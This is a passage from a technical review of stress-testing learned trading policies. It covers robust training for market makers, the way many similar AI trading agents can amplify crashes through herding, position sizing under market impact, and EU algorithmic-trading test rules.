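| Liquidity dry-out | 989 | 984 | 31.5 | 41.6 | 934 | 942 |
| Buy imbalance | 2,644 | 2,649 | 16.9 | 28.4 | 2,370 | 2,485 |
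| Sell imbalance | 2,587 | 2,575 | 12.9 | 23.4 | 2,234 | 2,382 |
| Poor fills | 429 | 384 | 27.4 | 34.7 | 401 | 365 |

In the dry-out, the robust policy also cut the average maximum drawdown from 22.3 to 4.0. Both policies still earned only about half their calm-market profit because about half as many orders arrived, which no training method can change. The selection rule also mattered, since the robust policy selected for profit had a Sharpe ratio of 29.5 in the dry-out, slightly below the standard policy's.

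The robust policy's Sharpe ratio was 23% higher than the standard policy's in the calm market, 22% higher under price stress and 27% higher with poor fills. These gains are similar, so the policy was steadier in general but had little extra resistance to price stress or poor fills. The improvement was much larger under the two order imbalances, at 68% and 82%. When sellers dominated, the robust policy ended the day with an average of 53 units, compared with 125 for the standard policy. This fits the earlier adversarial training result, in which learning to hold less inventory provided the protection.

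Robust training can also move quotes away from the most profitable distance. With poor fills, the robust policy placed its buy orders 8.8 cents from the mid price, while the standard policy placed them at 8.0 cents. But the chance of a fill drops faster with distance in this scenario, so the most profitable distance is only about 6 cents, ignoring inventory risk. During training, the adversary could change the forecasts of prices and orders, but not the fill formula.

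The Sharpe ratios are implausible. A ratio of 38 means that a loss on a calm day would be 38 standard deviations below the average result. The likely cause is that fills in the simulator don't depend on price movements. At a share price of $200, roughly where Apple traded in 2019, a typical one-minute move is 12 cents. A real buy order 8 cents below the mid price would often fill because the price was falling through it, leaving the market maker with an immediate loss. Traders call this adverse selection, and Chen and colleagues list its absence among their limitations. Their simulation measures how much robust training smooths a large, safe profit, but it provides little evidence about protection from serious losses.

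### Real prices with formula fills

For the test on real data from 2020, Chen and colleagues trained on 144 days of 2019, validated on the 48 trading days up to 28 February 2020, and tested on the next 48. They used two heavily traded stocks, Apple and Tesla, and two that trade less, McCormick and Twilio.

| Stock, 2020 | Sharpe, standard | Sharpe, profit-selected | Sharpe, Sharpe-selected | Profit, standard | Profit, profit-selected | Profit, Sharpe-selected |
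|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Apple | 1.87 | 4.55 | 5.52 | 419 | 468 | 207 |
| Tesla | 1.57 | 2.41 | 3.95 | 1,394 | 1,547 | 1,067 |
| MKC | −0.73 | −0.74 | −0.79 | −669 | −610 | −721 |
| TWLO | −0.08 | 0.43 | −0.27 | −74 | 92 | −152 |

For Apple, selecting the policy by Sharpe ratio nearly tripled the ratio but halved the profit. The policy selected by profit beat the standard one on both measures, so it is easier to defend. On real data, the robust policies differed from the standard one mainly in posting smaller orders. Shrinking every order equally would barely change the Sharpe ratio, so these policies must have reduced their orders more at bad moments than at good ones.

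For TWLO, the two selection rules gave results of opposite sign. Many other robust settings also beat the standard policy on this stock, so the problem seems to be choosing a setting from validation data that ended just before the crash. With 48 test days, a daily Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.15, so the Sharpe-selected policy's loss could be partly bad luck.

Every learned policy lost money on MKC. A classical market-making rule, based on Avellaneda and Stoikov's model, lost only 1.12 because it hardly traded. The robust policies could also have quoted tiny quantities, and would have done so if they had maximised their worst-case result over a set of scenarios that included losses like these. Either the set left out such losses or the training did not find the best policy.

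This test uses real prices and incoming order counts, but the fills still come from a formula that depends only on the quote's distance from the mid price. No queue forms ahead of the policy's orders, and a collapse in depth has no direct effect on its fills. The 2020 Apple test data had more orders and wider spreads than the validation data. The formula produces more fills when there are more orders, and the standard policy's profit rose from 197 in the 2019 test to 419 in 2020. The test therefore covers the price swings of March 2020 but leaves out much of the liquidity shock.

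### Thin stocks and liquidity shocks

Chen and colleagues infer that liquidity largely determines how much robustness helps. The results on real stocks point that way, but they do not contradict the improvement in the simulated dry-out, because the simulated market stays much more liquid than the real ones even under stress. About 13 buy orders arrive per minute at midday in the dry-out, compared with about 6 for TWLO and only 2.6 for MKC, which received none in at least a quarter of minutes. The robust policy may stop helping somewhere between 13 and 3 buy orders per minute.

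A stock that is always thin also poses a different problem from one that suddenly becomes thin. The MKC policies were trained on MKC data, so scarce orders were normal for them. A policy trained on Apple would enter a shock with quotes and inventory suited to a busy market, and its inputs would move outside their training range. It might do worse than the MKC policies because it was not trained on thin markets, or better because it could sell its inventory once the shock ended. The data cannot settle this because they include only two thin stocks, which also differ from the liquid ones in price and spread.

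A direct test would use a single stock. For one hour of the day, the tester could keep each of Apple's recorded orders with a probability of 5%, which brings the arrival rate close to MKC's. The fill formula should also produce worse fills during that hour. Comparing a policy trained on normal Apple data with one trained on permanently thinned Apple data would separate the effect of surprise from the effect of thinness.

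### Scenario sets for market impact

The policies above trade too little to move prices much. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance*, Ma and Huang (2025) study policies for larger traders. These policies learn from historical replay, then trade in a market where their buying raises the price and their selling lowers it.

Robust training represents this mismatch by adding a perturbation $u$ to the forecast probabilities of the next state. With five possible prices listed from highest to lowest, the impact of a purchase might add $u=(0.05,\,0.05,\,-0.10,\,0,\,0)$, which moves ten percentage points of probability from the middle price to the two higher ones. A symmetric set of perturbations limits only the size of $u$, so it also includes $(0,\,0,\,-0.10,\,0.05,\,0.05)$. The policy then guards against its own purchases pushing the price down, an effect they would not have.

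Ma and Huang replace the symmetric set with an elliptic one:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lVert u-u_n\rVert\le\beta$$

The points $u_n$ are called foci, and $\beta$ sets the size. One focus at zero gives the usual symmetric ball. Two foci give an ellipse, like the one a pencil draws inside a loop of string around two pins. If the foci are zero and the upward perturbation above, and $\beta$ is 0.15, the set includes the upward perturbation, whose total distance from the foci is 0.12, and excludes the downward one, whose total distance is 0.22. After a sale, the designer would place the second focus in the opposite direction.

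For some choices of foci and distance, the worst perturbation has a closed form, so training needs only a small correction at each update, without a separate search. The table uses the five-price example and assumes that each step in price changes the agent's future profit by one unit. It shows the change in expected profit under the actual impact, the worst case in the ellipse, and the worst case in the smallest ball that contains the actual impact.

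| Agent's position after buying | Actual impact | Worst in ellipse | Worst in ball |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Still has to buy more | −0.15 | −0.23 | −0.39 |
| Holds what it bought | +0.15 | −0.08 | −0.39 |

The ellipse is less pessimistic in both cases, especially for the agent that holds its purchase. But this is a weakness in a liquidity shock, when a market maker often buys from people selling into a falling market and loses money even though its own trades didn't cause the fall. A developer who wants protection from both the market maker's own impact and this kind of fall would need to let other settings vary as well.

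Ma and Huang trained agents on a year of data without impact and tested them from June to December 2022, with impact simulated from reconstructed order books. These are the annualised Sharpe ratios:

| Asset | Momentum rule | Standard training | Symmetric set | Elliptic set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| META | −0.95 | 1.74 | −0.28 | 2.48 |
| MSFT | 1.10 | −1.75 | −0.82 | 1.20 |
| SPY | 1.69 | −1.64 | 0.17 | 1.60 |

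The elliptic policy beat the other learned policies on all three assets. On SPY, however, the momentum rule had a higher Sharpe ratio, contrary to Ma and Huang's claim that the elliptic policy always had the highest. The momentum rule also had the smallest drawdown on every asset. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from six months of data has a standard error of about 1.4, so most of these differences are weak evidence. On META, the elliptic policy turned \$100,000 into \$138,011, compared with \$120,347 for the standard policy. Lower impact costs could explain the whole \$17,664 gap only if the standard policy lost at least that much to impact, so some of the gap may come from luckier bets on the price.

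A second experiment by Ma and Huang isolates impact better by running each multi-asset portfolio with and without it. They measured the gap as the absolute difference in final value divided by the starting cash. If a portfolio starts with \$100 million and ends at \$110 million without impact and \$104 million with it, the gap is 6%. The gap rose sharply with portfolio size for the standard policy but stayed small for the elliptic one, even at around \$200 million.

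This is the closest the paper comes to a liquidity shock, because cutting a book's depth to a tenth increases an order's share of the book as much as making the order ten times larger. Under the square-root rule, multiplying order sizes by ten should make the relative gap about 3.2 times as large if the policy trades the same fraction of its portfolio. A policy can also keep its gap small by trading rarely, so a tester should report turnover alongside the gap. The experiment compares the elliptic policy only with the standard one, so it doesn't show whether a symmetric set would have scaled just as well.

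### When extra information hurts

A policy's inputs can make it more fragile too. Yang (2026), in *When Valid Signals Fail*, trained an agent to trade 20 large US stocks and an index fund, using PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm) and data from 2023 and 2024. A language model read each day's news and company filings and scored them for direction, importance, contradictions and novelty. Different versions of the agent received these scores, economic indicators such as expected volatility and Treasury yields, or both.

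| Inputs added to price data | Sharpe, January–June 2025 | Sharpe, July–December 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| News scores | −0.41 | 1.00 |
| Economic indicators | −0.01 | 1.10 |
| Both | −0.27 | 1.04 |

In the first half of 2025, which included the tariff shock, the agent with news scores lost 16.4% on average, compared with 5.0% for the agent with prices alone. Its maximum drawdown was also larger, at 42% compared with 35%. In the calmer second half, it did better than the price-only agent. Yang argues that the scores were valid predictors, but that the shock changed the relationship between news and returns that the policy relied on. The scores also have fixed limits, so even in a crisis they can look like scores from an ordinary day.

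The evidence that the scores predicted returns well is weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract reports an information coefficient, the rank correlation between a score and later returns, above 0.15 on held-out data. In the detailed results, the average coefficients are only 0.01 to 0.04 and come from the training period. The values above 0.15 are ratios of the average coefficient to its standard deviation. Yang tuned the model's instructions on data from January 2025, and in February the ratio was slightly negative. The scores may therefore have hurt performance because they were mostly noise.

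None of the differences between agents is statistically significant. With five training seeds, the gap of 0.42 in the first half is about one standard error. The economic indicators gave no clear protection either. The average drawdown hardly changed, although results varied less between seeds.

Yang also raised trading costs from 0 to 50 basis points and found that the agent given only prices stayed ahead of the one given both kinds of extra input. As in the hedging test with doubled costs, every order was still filled. The test also used a single seed, with which the agent given both inputs had a Sharpe ratio of 0.67 at the standard cost. In the main results, that agent's Sharpe ratio averages −0.27 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.28. None of five values can lie more than two standard deviations from their mean, so the cost test must have used different runs, which makes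 it hard to combine with the main results.

### The price of robustness in calm markets

In Chen and colleagues' simulation, robust training reduced calm-market profit by 2.1%, similar to the 3% in the first adversarial market-making study. It also reduced average profit in four of the five stresses. The benefit was lower variation in profit, so its value depends on how much the owner cares about bad days.

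If each day is valued by its CVaR, the estimated average of its worst 10% of outcomes, the robust policy is worth 22 less than the standard policy on a calm day, 8 more in a dry-out and 148 more when sellers dominate. If all other days were calm, the robust policy would break even with dry-outs on about 74% of days, or with sellers dominating on only 13%. The stricter score suggested earlier uses only the CVaR of each policy's worst scenario, which is poor fills for both. By that score, the standard policy does better, with 401 against 365.

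The real-data results do not look like insurance either. This table shows how much more or less each robust policy earned than the standard one.

| Stock | Profit-selected, 2019 | Profit-selected, 2020 | Sharpe-selected, 2019 | Sharpe-selected, 2020 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Apple | +24 | +49 | −22 | −212 |
| Tesla | −59 | +153 | −2,605 | −327 |
| MKC | +65 | +59 | +65 | −51 |
| TWLO | +83 | +166 | +64 | −79 |

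The profit-selected policies earned more in seven of the eight tests, including three of the four in calm 2019. The Sharpe-selected policies earned less on all four stocks in 2020, when protection against shocks should have helped. Robust training may help even in calm markets by making a policy less sensitive to small errors in the forecasts. The comparison somewhat favors robust training, though, because Chen and colleagues could choose among many robust settings for each stock. It would be fairer to train the standard policy with as many random seeds as there were robust settings and pick the best run on the same validation data.

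In liquid markets, robust training compares well with trading less, which also reduces risk. To match the robust policy's standard deviation in the calm simulation, the standard policy would have to cut its size by about 20%, which would lower its profit by the same share. The robust policy's profit was only 2% lower. For Apple in 2020, halving the standard policy's size would have left a profit of about 210 with a standard deviation of 112. The Sharpe-selected robust policy earned almost the same profit with a standard deviation of about 37. For MKC, not trading would have beaten every learned policy in both years.

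## When many policies react to the same shock

The tests of shock-resistant training above put one policy at a time into a market whose other traders reacted to it little or not at all. In a real market, a learned policy may trade alongside many similar ones. Developers tend to use the same public data, the same few algorithms and similar rewards, so their policies may respond to a falling price in much the same way. A policy can then pass its stress test and still fail in a real shock, because similar policies would be selling at the same moment and using up the buy orders that were available to it in the test.

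Under the square-root rule, selling 1% of a day's volume moves the price by about 0.4% when daily volatility is 4%. If 25 policies each sell that much at once, they sell a quarter of the day's volume, and the price moves by 2%. A test of one policy alone would show only a fifth of the fall that they all face.

### From price fall to selling to thinner depth

When the price falls, some policies sell because they have learned to cut losses or because a risk rule requires them to hold less when volatility rises. Their orders use up bids while market makers post less depth, as they usually do in volatile markets. The next sales move the price further, which triggers more selling.

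Suppose $n$ policies each sell $q$ shares for every 1% that the price falls, and each share sold lowers the price by $k$ percent. A fall of 1% then causes a further fall of $g=nqk$ percent, which causes another of $g^2$ percent, and so on. An initial fall $x$ grows to

$$x\,(1+g+g^2+\dots)=\frac{x}{1-g}\qquad\text{for } g<1$$

If one policy sells 1,000 shares per 1% fall, and 1,000 shares lower the price by 0.004%, then $g$ is 0.004 and an initial fall of 2% stays at about 2%. With 100 such policies, $g$ is 0.4 and the fall grows to 3.3%. If depth then halves, each share has twice the impact, $g$ is 0.8, and the fall reaches 10%. Once $g$ reaches 1, the selling stops only when the sellers run out of shares or new buyers arrive. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) derives a multiplier for linear impact in a study of AI advisers that manage retail clients' money.

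The loop also makes it harder to define a robust policy. A market maker that holds less inventory and stops quoting in a shock gets a better stress score. If every market maker learns to do this, depth disappears sooner for all of them, and testing a single policy cannot reveal this effect.

*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026) finds, in a theoretical model, that this withdrawal can be abrupt. When the capital of trend-following traders passes a threshold, market makers leave all at once, and they return only after that capital has dropped well below the threshold. The model describes crypto markets that set prices by formula rather than through order books, but the result is still a reason to test scenarios in which depth stays low for a while after the selling stops.

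### Adding similar policies to a test

A tester can add the loop to any reactive simulator by running copies of the frozen policy alongside the original.

| What to vary | Values to try | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Number of similar policies | 0, 10, 30, 100, 300 | How much company the policy can take before it fails |
| Decision times | All at once, evenly staggered, each on its own cycle | How much of the loss comes from acting together |
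| Orders per sale | 1, 2, 4 | Whether slower selling protects the group |
| Similarity | Exact copies, new training seeds, different designs | Whether the policies need to be identical to do damage |

Every run should use the same random draws, so that the cost of crowding can be measured as the original policy's loss when it trades alongside copies minus its loss when it trades alone. Adding copies also increases the total amount for sale. To separate this effect from that of having more agents, the tester can repeat the runs with the same total holdings divided among more agents.

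Nobody knows how many similar policies a real market contains, so the most useful result is the number of copies at which the policy breaks its loss limit, along with their combined holdings as a share of daily volume. A firm can at least compare that number with its own accounts. If the policy fails with 20 copies and the firm plans to run it in 30 accounts, those accounts are enough to break the limit even if no competitor uses a similar policy.

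### Measured decisions in a simulated crash

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) ran an experiment of this kind with agents built on language models. They first measured how three models trade. Each model received 108 market descriptions three times each, and answered every time with one order to buy, sell or hold. The descriptions covered three stocks and nine five-minute price changes, from −6% to +6%. The agent held 300 shares, which were either newly bought or worth 3% less than it had paid. Half of the descriptions contained a report of bad news.

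Without the news, the models behaved quite differently. The model gpt-5.6-luna never traded. After a 6% fall, deepseek-v4-flash sold in 89% of cases when its position was at a loss. After falls, gemini-3.5-flash bought in up to 67% of cases when its position was new, but sold in up to 33% when its position was at a loss.

Wang and Saxena used these frequencies as trading probabilities. Each simulated agent holds 300 shares and decides every 240 seconds, a delay they had measured in a published trading system. The simulator interpolates between the measured cases using the latest five-minute price change and the agent's own gain or loss, then draws an action at random from the resulting probabilities. An agent that sells places one order for its whole position.

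The simulation covers an hour of trading in one stock, which is worth a constant \$100. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below \$100. Each share sold lowers the price by \$0.0004 in calm conditions and by up to five times as much when recent volatility is high.

In such a market, steady selling at $s$ shares a second lowers the price by about $s/80$ dollars, because at that price the value traders buy as fast as the seller sells. To imitate the crash of 2010, Wang and Saxena added a program that sells 220,000 shares in five minutes, or 733 a second. The formula gives a fall of 9.2%, the same as in their simulation without agents.

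The fall deepened to 13.8% with 200 agents using the DeepSeek probabilities, 17.3% with 400, and 23.7% with 800. With 800 Gemini agents it deepened only to 11.6%, and Luna agents had no effect. A smaller sell program lowered the price by 2.6% by itself and by an average of 6.7% with 400 DeepSeek agents.

The next table shows how the result for 400 agents depends on the setup. Each number is the average deepest fall below \$100, in percent.

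| Setup | Without agents | With 400 agents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Main setup, DeepSeek probabilities | 9.2 | 17.3 |
| Decisions every 60 seconds | 9.2 | 35.9 |
| Half as much buying by value traders | 18.4 | 31.6 |
| Price impact does not rise with volatility | 9.2 | 13.4 |
| Each agent on its own cycle of 60 to 600 seconds | 9.2 | 13.3 |
| Each sale split into two orders | 9.2 | 13.2 |
| Each sale split into four orders | 9.2 | 11.2 |
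| Equal mix of the three models | 9.2 | 12.8 |
| Exchange pauses trading (Limit Up-Limit Down) | 9.2 | 12.9 |

Keeping price impact constant roughly halved the agents' contribution to the fall, from 8.1 points to 4.2. About half of that contribution therefore depends on thinning liquidity, which a simulator with fixed depth would leave out. Having the agents decide faster made the crash much worse, because more of them sold before the value traders could absorb the earlier orders.

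Splitting and spreading orders also raises the number of agents needed to start a crash. Wang and Saxena tested this with a false news report, rather than a sell program, as the trigger, and counted a fall of at least 5% as a crash. With 200 agents, the market crashed in about 90% of runs when each sale was a single order, in 13% to 17% when it was split into two, and in none when it was split into four. With 400 agents, it crashed in every run under either split. When each agent had its own cycle, the market crashed in 13% of runs with 400 agents and 97% with 600.

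Block orders probably explain much of the difference. If 200 agents sell 60,000 shares evenly over 240 seconds, the formula gives a fall of only 3.1%. But one 300-share order can move the price by 60 cents in a volatile market, compared with 12 cents in a calm one, so a few orders close together can push the fall past 5%. Smaller orders reduce these jumps. The explanation also fits the runs with constant price impact, in which 200 agents never crashed the market.

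### Limits outside the model

Wang and Saxena tested two limits that operate without calling the language model. One freezes new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, and the other bars any agent from trading once it has lost 3%. Either limit alone brought the 17.3% crash back to 9.2%. With the smaller sell program, the freeze removed the agents' entire effect, leaving a fall of 2.6%, while the loss limit left a fall of 3.3%.

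A stop-loss, which sells the position at the same 3% loss, had the opposite effect. The price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks, because each forced sale pushed other agents past their own thresholds. A developer who tests a single agent could easily prefer the stop-loss, since one agent's sale would barely move the price.

The simulation may exaggerate the benefit of the loss limit, though. The agents' tendency to sell grows with their losses until they have lost 3%, and the limit stops them at that point. Agents that started selling heavily after a 1% loss would place many of their orders before the limit stopped them. Agents also benefit from waiting because value traders always pull the price back, as in Zhu and colleagues' simulation. When Wang and Saxena tested a lasting 8% drop in the share's value, agents that sold still did worse than investors who held, but even then the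 value traders brought the price back to the new value.

### What the measured decisions leave uncertain

Each probability comes from only nine answers. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers, the crash with 400 DeepSeek agents ranged from 15.8% to 18.1%, so that result is fairly stable. The smaller sell program is much less predictable. It led to a crash in anywhere from 40% to 100% of runs with 300 DeepSeek agents, and anywhere from 0% to 100% with 800 Gemini agents.

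The sampling ranges do not cover errors in the setup. The models answered questions about five-minute falls of up to 6%, but the sell program alone moves the price by 9.2% in five minutes. The deepest part of the crash therefore depends on decisions that nobody measured. The agents also draw their actions independently once the simulator has set their probabilities. Real agents that read the same text might make the same mistake together, which would make the selling more abrupt. Differences in their instructions would have the opposite effect. When Wang and Saxena gave the agents five investor personalities, the fall with 400 agents was 14.1%.

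They also checked the method by letting a language model make live decisions in the simulated market, using 10,003 calls. The market crashed as often as it had with the measured probabilities. However, the check used Luna and the news report, and Luna doesn't trade on price changes alone. The check is therefore only weak evidence that the method works for the DeepSeek agents, whose reaction to falling prices produced the 17.3%.

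A tester with a reinforcement learning policy can avoid most of these problems by running the actual network in every copy. The remaining uncertainty is mainly about the buyers. With 400 agents, halving the value traders' demand increased the fall from 17.3% to 31.6%, a bigger change than doubling the number of agents caused. A test with many sellers should therefore include several assumptions about who buys and how quickly.

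### Learned investors and a run on a fund

*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compares language models with Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns in each state. The experiment has no order book, but it has the same basic problem, in which one investor's exit makes staying worse for everyone else.

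Fifty investors own a fund, and 30 of them choose whether to redeem their shares early. Redeeming pays 1. The fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay them, so if $W$ investors redeem, staying pays

$$2\theta\,\frac{50-1.25\,W}{50-W}$$

where $\theta$ measures the strength of the economy on a scale from 0 to 1. At $\theta=0.6$, staying pays 1.2 if nobody redeems, 1.0 if 20 investors do, and 0.79 if the other 29 all do. Between about 0.5 and 0.77, the best choice depends on what an investor expects the others to do.

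After 500,000 rounds of training, the Q-learning investors all redeemed when the value was below about 0.56 and all stayed invested when it was above. An investor who expects each of the others to redeem with probability one half would use the same cutoff. The language-model investors all ran DeepSeek's R1 with identical instructions, but at values in the middle range some redeemed and others stayed because they formed different expectations about one another.

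The Q-learners' coordination became harmful when Anand and colleagues added default risk. Staying now paid out with probability $\theta$ and otherwise paid nothing, but the average payoff was the same as before. The language models hardly changed their behaviour, but the Q-learners redeemed even when the economy was strong and staying was clearly better. Each default lowers the estimated value of staying by 10%. At $\theta=0.8$, staying is worth 1.6 on average if nobody redeems, and five defaults in a row would lower an estimate of 1.6 to 0.94, less than the certain payment of 1 for redeeming. The investor then redeems and rarely tries staying again, so it seldom corrects the estimate. Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect.

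A trading policy could learn the same habit if its training contains many shocks in which holding a position lost money. Every policy trained that way might then sell in mild shocks too. A tester can check for this by including mild shocks in which holding the position makes money and counting how many of the copies sell anyway.

Q-learners don't always coordinate more than language models. When each investor received a slightly different private estimate of $\theta$, the language models all reasoned in terms of a common cutoff, and their redemptions closely matched economic theory. With the noisier estimates, some Q-learners redeemed while others stayed, and more redeemed than theory predicts. A summary by the same economists, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, describes Q-learners as unresponsive to private signals, which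 does not fit the working paper's results. These results give testers a reason to run the copies both on identical market data and on slightly different data.

The experiment used one language model and a Q-learning method much simpler than the neural networks in most trading policies. Its investors never see a price fall while others are selling. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how training can create a shared habit than of how large a market crash would be.

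### Shared models or shared rules

Kohli's simulation distinguishes agents that share opinions from those that share risk rules. Each client's agent forms a view of 20 assets, adjusts the portfolio, checks its risk and trades. Some agents aim for a fixed level of volatility, so they halve their exposure if measured volatility reaches twice their target. Others halve their exposure after the client's portfolio falls 15% from a peak. Because the agents measure volatility from the same prices, many sell on the same day.

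Kohli estimates that the agents' opinions are worth only about two independent opinions, however many clients they serve. The estimate assumes that 40% of the variation in views comes from the individual client, and that 48% of the rest is common to all language models. It also uses StatCounter's figures on chatbot usage, in which one provider has 80.5% of the market. Even if usage were spread across a very large number of providers, the estimate would rise only to 3.5.

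Spreading clients across more providers hardly changed the worst market-wide selling, which Kohli measures by the worst 1% of five-day price moves caused by the agents. Shared risk rules moved money out of all assets, whereas shared opinions mostly moved it between them. Together, varying the risk thresholds, spreading trades over several days and capping participation reduced the worst market-wide selling by 63%.

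The design partly explains this result. Kohli keeps the bets based on these views small, with a typical tracking error (the variation in return relative to the client's standard portfolio) of 0.8%, while the risk rules can halve a client's exposure. In Wang and Saxena's market, the language model itself decides whether to sell everything, and mixing three models reduced the crash from 17.3% to 12.8%. The choice of model probably matters more when the model, rather than a separate rule, controls the size of a sale.

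The number of agents using each model may also be a poor guide to who is selling. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026) studies a simulated market with five agents on each of three small language models, and examines how text changes which models supply the orders. A tester should therefore measure how much each model's agents sell during the shock, as well as how many agents use it.

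*Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) followed 200 agents over seven US trading days in October 2026. The agents came from four model families and worked in groups of ten, some isolated and others able to exchange messages. In two of the families, the groups that communicated ended up with far more stocks in common than the isolated group. But isolated groups converged too, sometimes completely, so common holdings alone don't prove that agents copy each other. Fayaz and colleagues recommend measuring herding as the convergence beyond that of a group with no contact.

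Comparing isolated and communicating agents shows how much of the overlap in holdings communication causes, but a stress test has to account for the total overlap. If isolated agents have 60% of their holdings in common and communicating agents have 75%, communication accounts for 15 percentage points, but all 75% could come up for sale together. The evidence on communication is also limited, because 20 groups spread over four families and five communication regimes leave only about one group for each combination.

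### Simulated crashes and observed markets

Traders have sold together in real crashes, but the well-documented cases involve simpler strategies than learned policies. Kohli cites October 1987, when investors managed \$60 billion to \$90 billion of shares under formulas that required selling as prices fell, and August 2007, when quantitative funds with similar positions cut them at the same time. These episodes are good evidence that traders who follow the same rules can end up selling together. The evidence about Q-learning and language-model agents in a crash comes from simulations, including Kohli's estimate that AI advisers with 10% of the market would have deepened the 2020 crash by 8.58 percentage points.

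In April 2026 the Bank of England told Parliament that it was simulating AI risks, with a focus on herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). In a June speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability warned that agents which respond similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility. The speech also describes experiments with the Bank for International Settlements and the Bundesbank to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding.

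In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026, he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the committee's assessment that month also considered many agents responding to similar information.

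Breeden cites a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, as evidence that trading firms have so far mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but adds that this could change quickly. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, published in October 2026, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents. Most of these agents supported decisions that people made and carried out, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Retail trading may be moving faster. Wang and Saxena cite a report by the broker Robinhood of more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026, though that figure doesn't show how many accounts trade the same stock or use the same model.

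Analysts could detect herding in market data before a crash by measuring how long runs of falling prices last. In Aldridge's model, each return is a random shock plus a push of size $\beta$, either in the direction of the last move (herding) or against it. Volatility and the frequency of large losses are the same in both cases. But when the push is as large as a typical shock, a run of falling prices lasts 6.3 periods on average under herding, compared with 1.2 when traders push against the last move.

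Counting how often consecutive returns have the same sign can distinguish the two. If the push is a tenth of a typical shock, about 2,700 returns, or seven trading days of one-minute data, are enough to keep the error rate to at most 5%. The same count works on a simulated market, where the tester can check whether adding copies of the policy makes price falls last longer. In a real market, it would reveal herding but not its source, since people who follow trends produce the same pattern.

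## Deciding whether to deploy, and at what size

After a stress test, a firm can reject the policy, retrain it, deploy it at a smaller size, or deploy it with limits on how it trades. The choice depends mainly on what caused the loss in the test.

| Main cause of the stressed loss | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own market impact | Deploy smaller | Impact costs fall faster than size |
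| A weakness in particular conditions, such as a slightly narrower spread | Retrain, then test on new scenarios | A smaller position has the same weakness |
| Conditions that an outside control can detect in time | Deploy with limits | The control can act before the loss grows |
| Losses at every useful size, or profits that depend on a simulator flaw | Reject | Neither size nor limits fix the policy |

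If the result is inconclusive, the firm should do more runs before it decides, rather than treat the result as a pass. It should also repeat the test after changing the size or adding a limit, because a learned policy observes how much it still has to sell and may trade a smaller order quite differently.

### From a loss limit to a position size

In the earlier example, selling one million shares in a stressed market cost \$894,000. Suppose the firm will accept only \$400,000. Under the square-root rule, the cost per share grows with the square root of the order size, so the total cost grows with size to the power 1.5. If an order of $Q$ shares costs $C$ and the firm accepts a loss of $L$, the largest order is

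$$Q_{\max}=Q\left(\frac{L}{C}\right)^{2/3}$$

The ratio of 400,000 to 894,000 is 0.447, and raising it to the two-thirds power gives 0.585, or about 585,000 shares. As a check, an order of that size is 11.7% of the stressed daily volume of five million shares, so its impact is 4% times the square root of 0.117, or 1.37%. On \$29.2 million of stock, that comes to \$400,000.

The acceptable order size depends heavily on whether the firm limits its loss in dollars or as a percentage of what it sells. A loss of \$400,000 is 0.8% of the original \$50 million order. If the firm instead limits its loss to 0.8% of whatever it sells, the order has to shrink to 200,000 shares, because halving the percentage cost requires cutting the order to a quarter of its size.

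The figure of 585,000 is too generous if any of several assumptions is wrong. Each row below changes one of them.

| Changed assumption | Largest order, shares |
|---|---:|
| None | 585,000 |
| Cost grows in proportion to size, as with a price gap after a trading halt | 447,000 |
| The impact constant is 1.5 instead of 1 | 446,000 |
| Four other firms sell the same amount at the same time | 342,000 |
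| Other traders' selling lowers the price by a further 3% during the order | 319,000 |
| The limit applies to the average of the worst 10% of days | 167,000 |

The limit on the worst days shrinks the order most because the square-root rule gives only an average cost. A seller who spreads an order evenly over a day with 4% volatility is also exposed to ordinary price movements. If these are normally distributed, they lower the average sale price by about 4.1% on the worst tenth of days, which is three times the impact cost of the 585,000-share order. A firm that scores policies by CVaR therefore cannot use average cost to decide what size to deploy them at.

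One assumption makes the size limit too low instead of too high. The calculation applies the full price move to every share, but a steady seller pays about two-thirds of it on average, which would raise the limit to 766,000 shares. The larger corrections in the table still outweigh this increase. The rule also doesn't account for trading speed, so the firm needs a separate cap on how much of the remaining order book the policy may use in a minute.

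A firm that expects a 3% fall from other traders' selling might round 319,000 down to 300,000. At that size, the average stressed loss is \$372,000.

### What the law requires

Legal texts use "stress test" for both load tests, which check whether the firm's computers keep working when messages and trades multiply, and behavior tests, which check whether the policy trades sensibly when liquidity fails. A policy would pass the load test if it sent every sell order on time, even into an empty order book.

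The main EU text is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), often called RTS 6, which applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm. Before a firm deploys or substantially updates an algorithm that leads to order execution, its testing must ensure that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, keeps working effectively in stressed markets, and can be switched off. The firm must run these tests away from its live trading systems, and a person designated by senior management must authorize the deployment. The regulation doesn't specify scenarios, a loss measure or a pass mark for the tests.

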